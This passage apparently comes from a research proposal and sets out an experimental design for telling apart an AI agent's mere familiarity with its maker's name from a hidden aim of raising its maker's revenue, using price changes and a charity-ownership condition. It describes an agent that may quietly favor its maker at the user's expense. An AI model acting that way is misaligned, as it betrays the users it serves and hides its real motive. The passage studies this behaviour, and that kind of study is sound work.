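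Self-favoring could still be a habit of choosing a familiar company name. Researchers could vary the price to test whether the agent is trying to increase its maker's revenue, because a higher price costs the user more but earns the owner more. An agent that simply likes its maker's name should react to a price increase equally strongly whoever owns the service, while an agent trying to increase its maker's revenue should react less strongly when its maker receives the money. Researchers could check this by adding a second ownership condition, in which the maker owns the service but gives all the revenue to an unrelated charity. If the agent's tolerance for high prices disappeared in that condition, familiarity with the name couldn't explain that tolerance.
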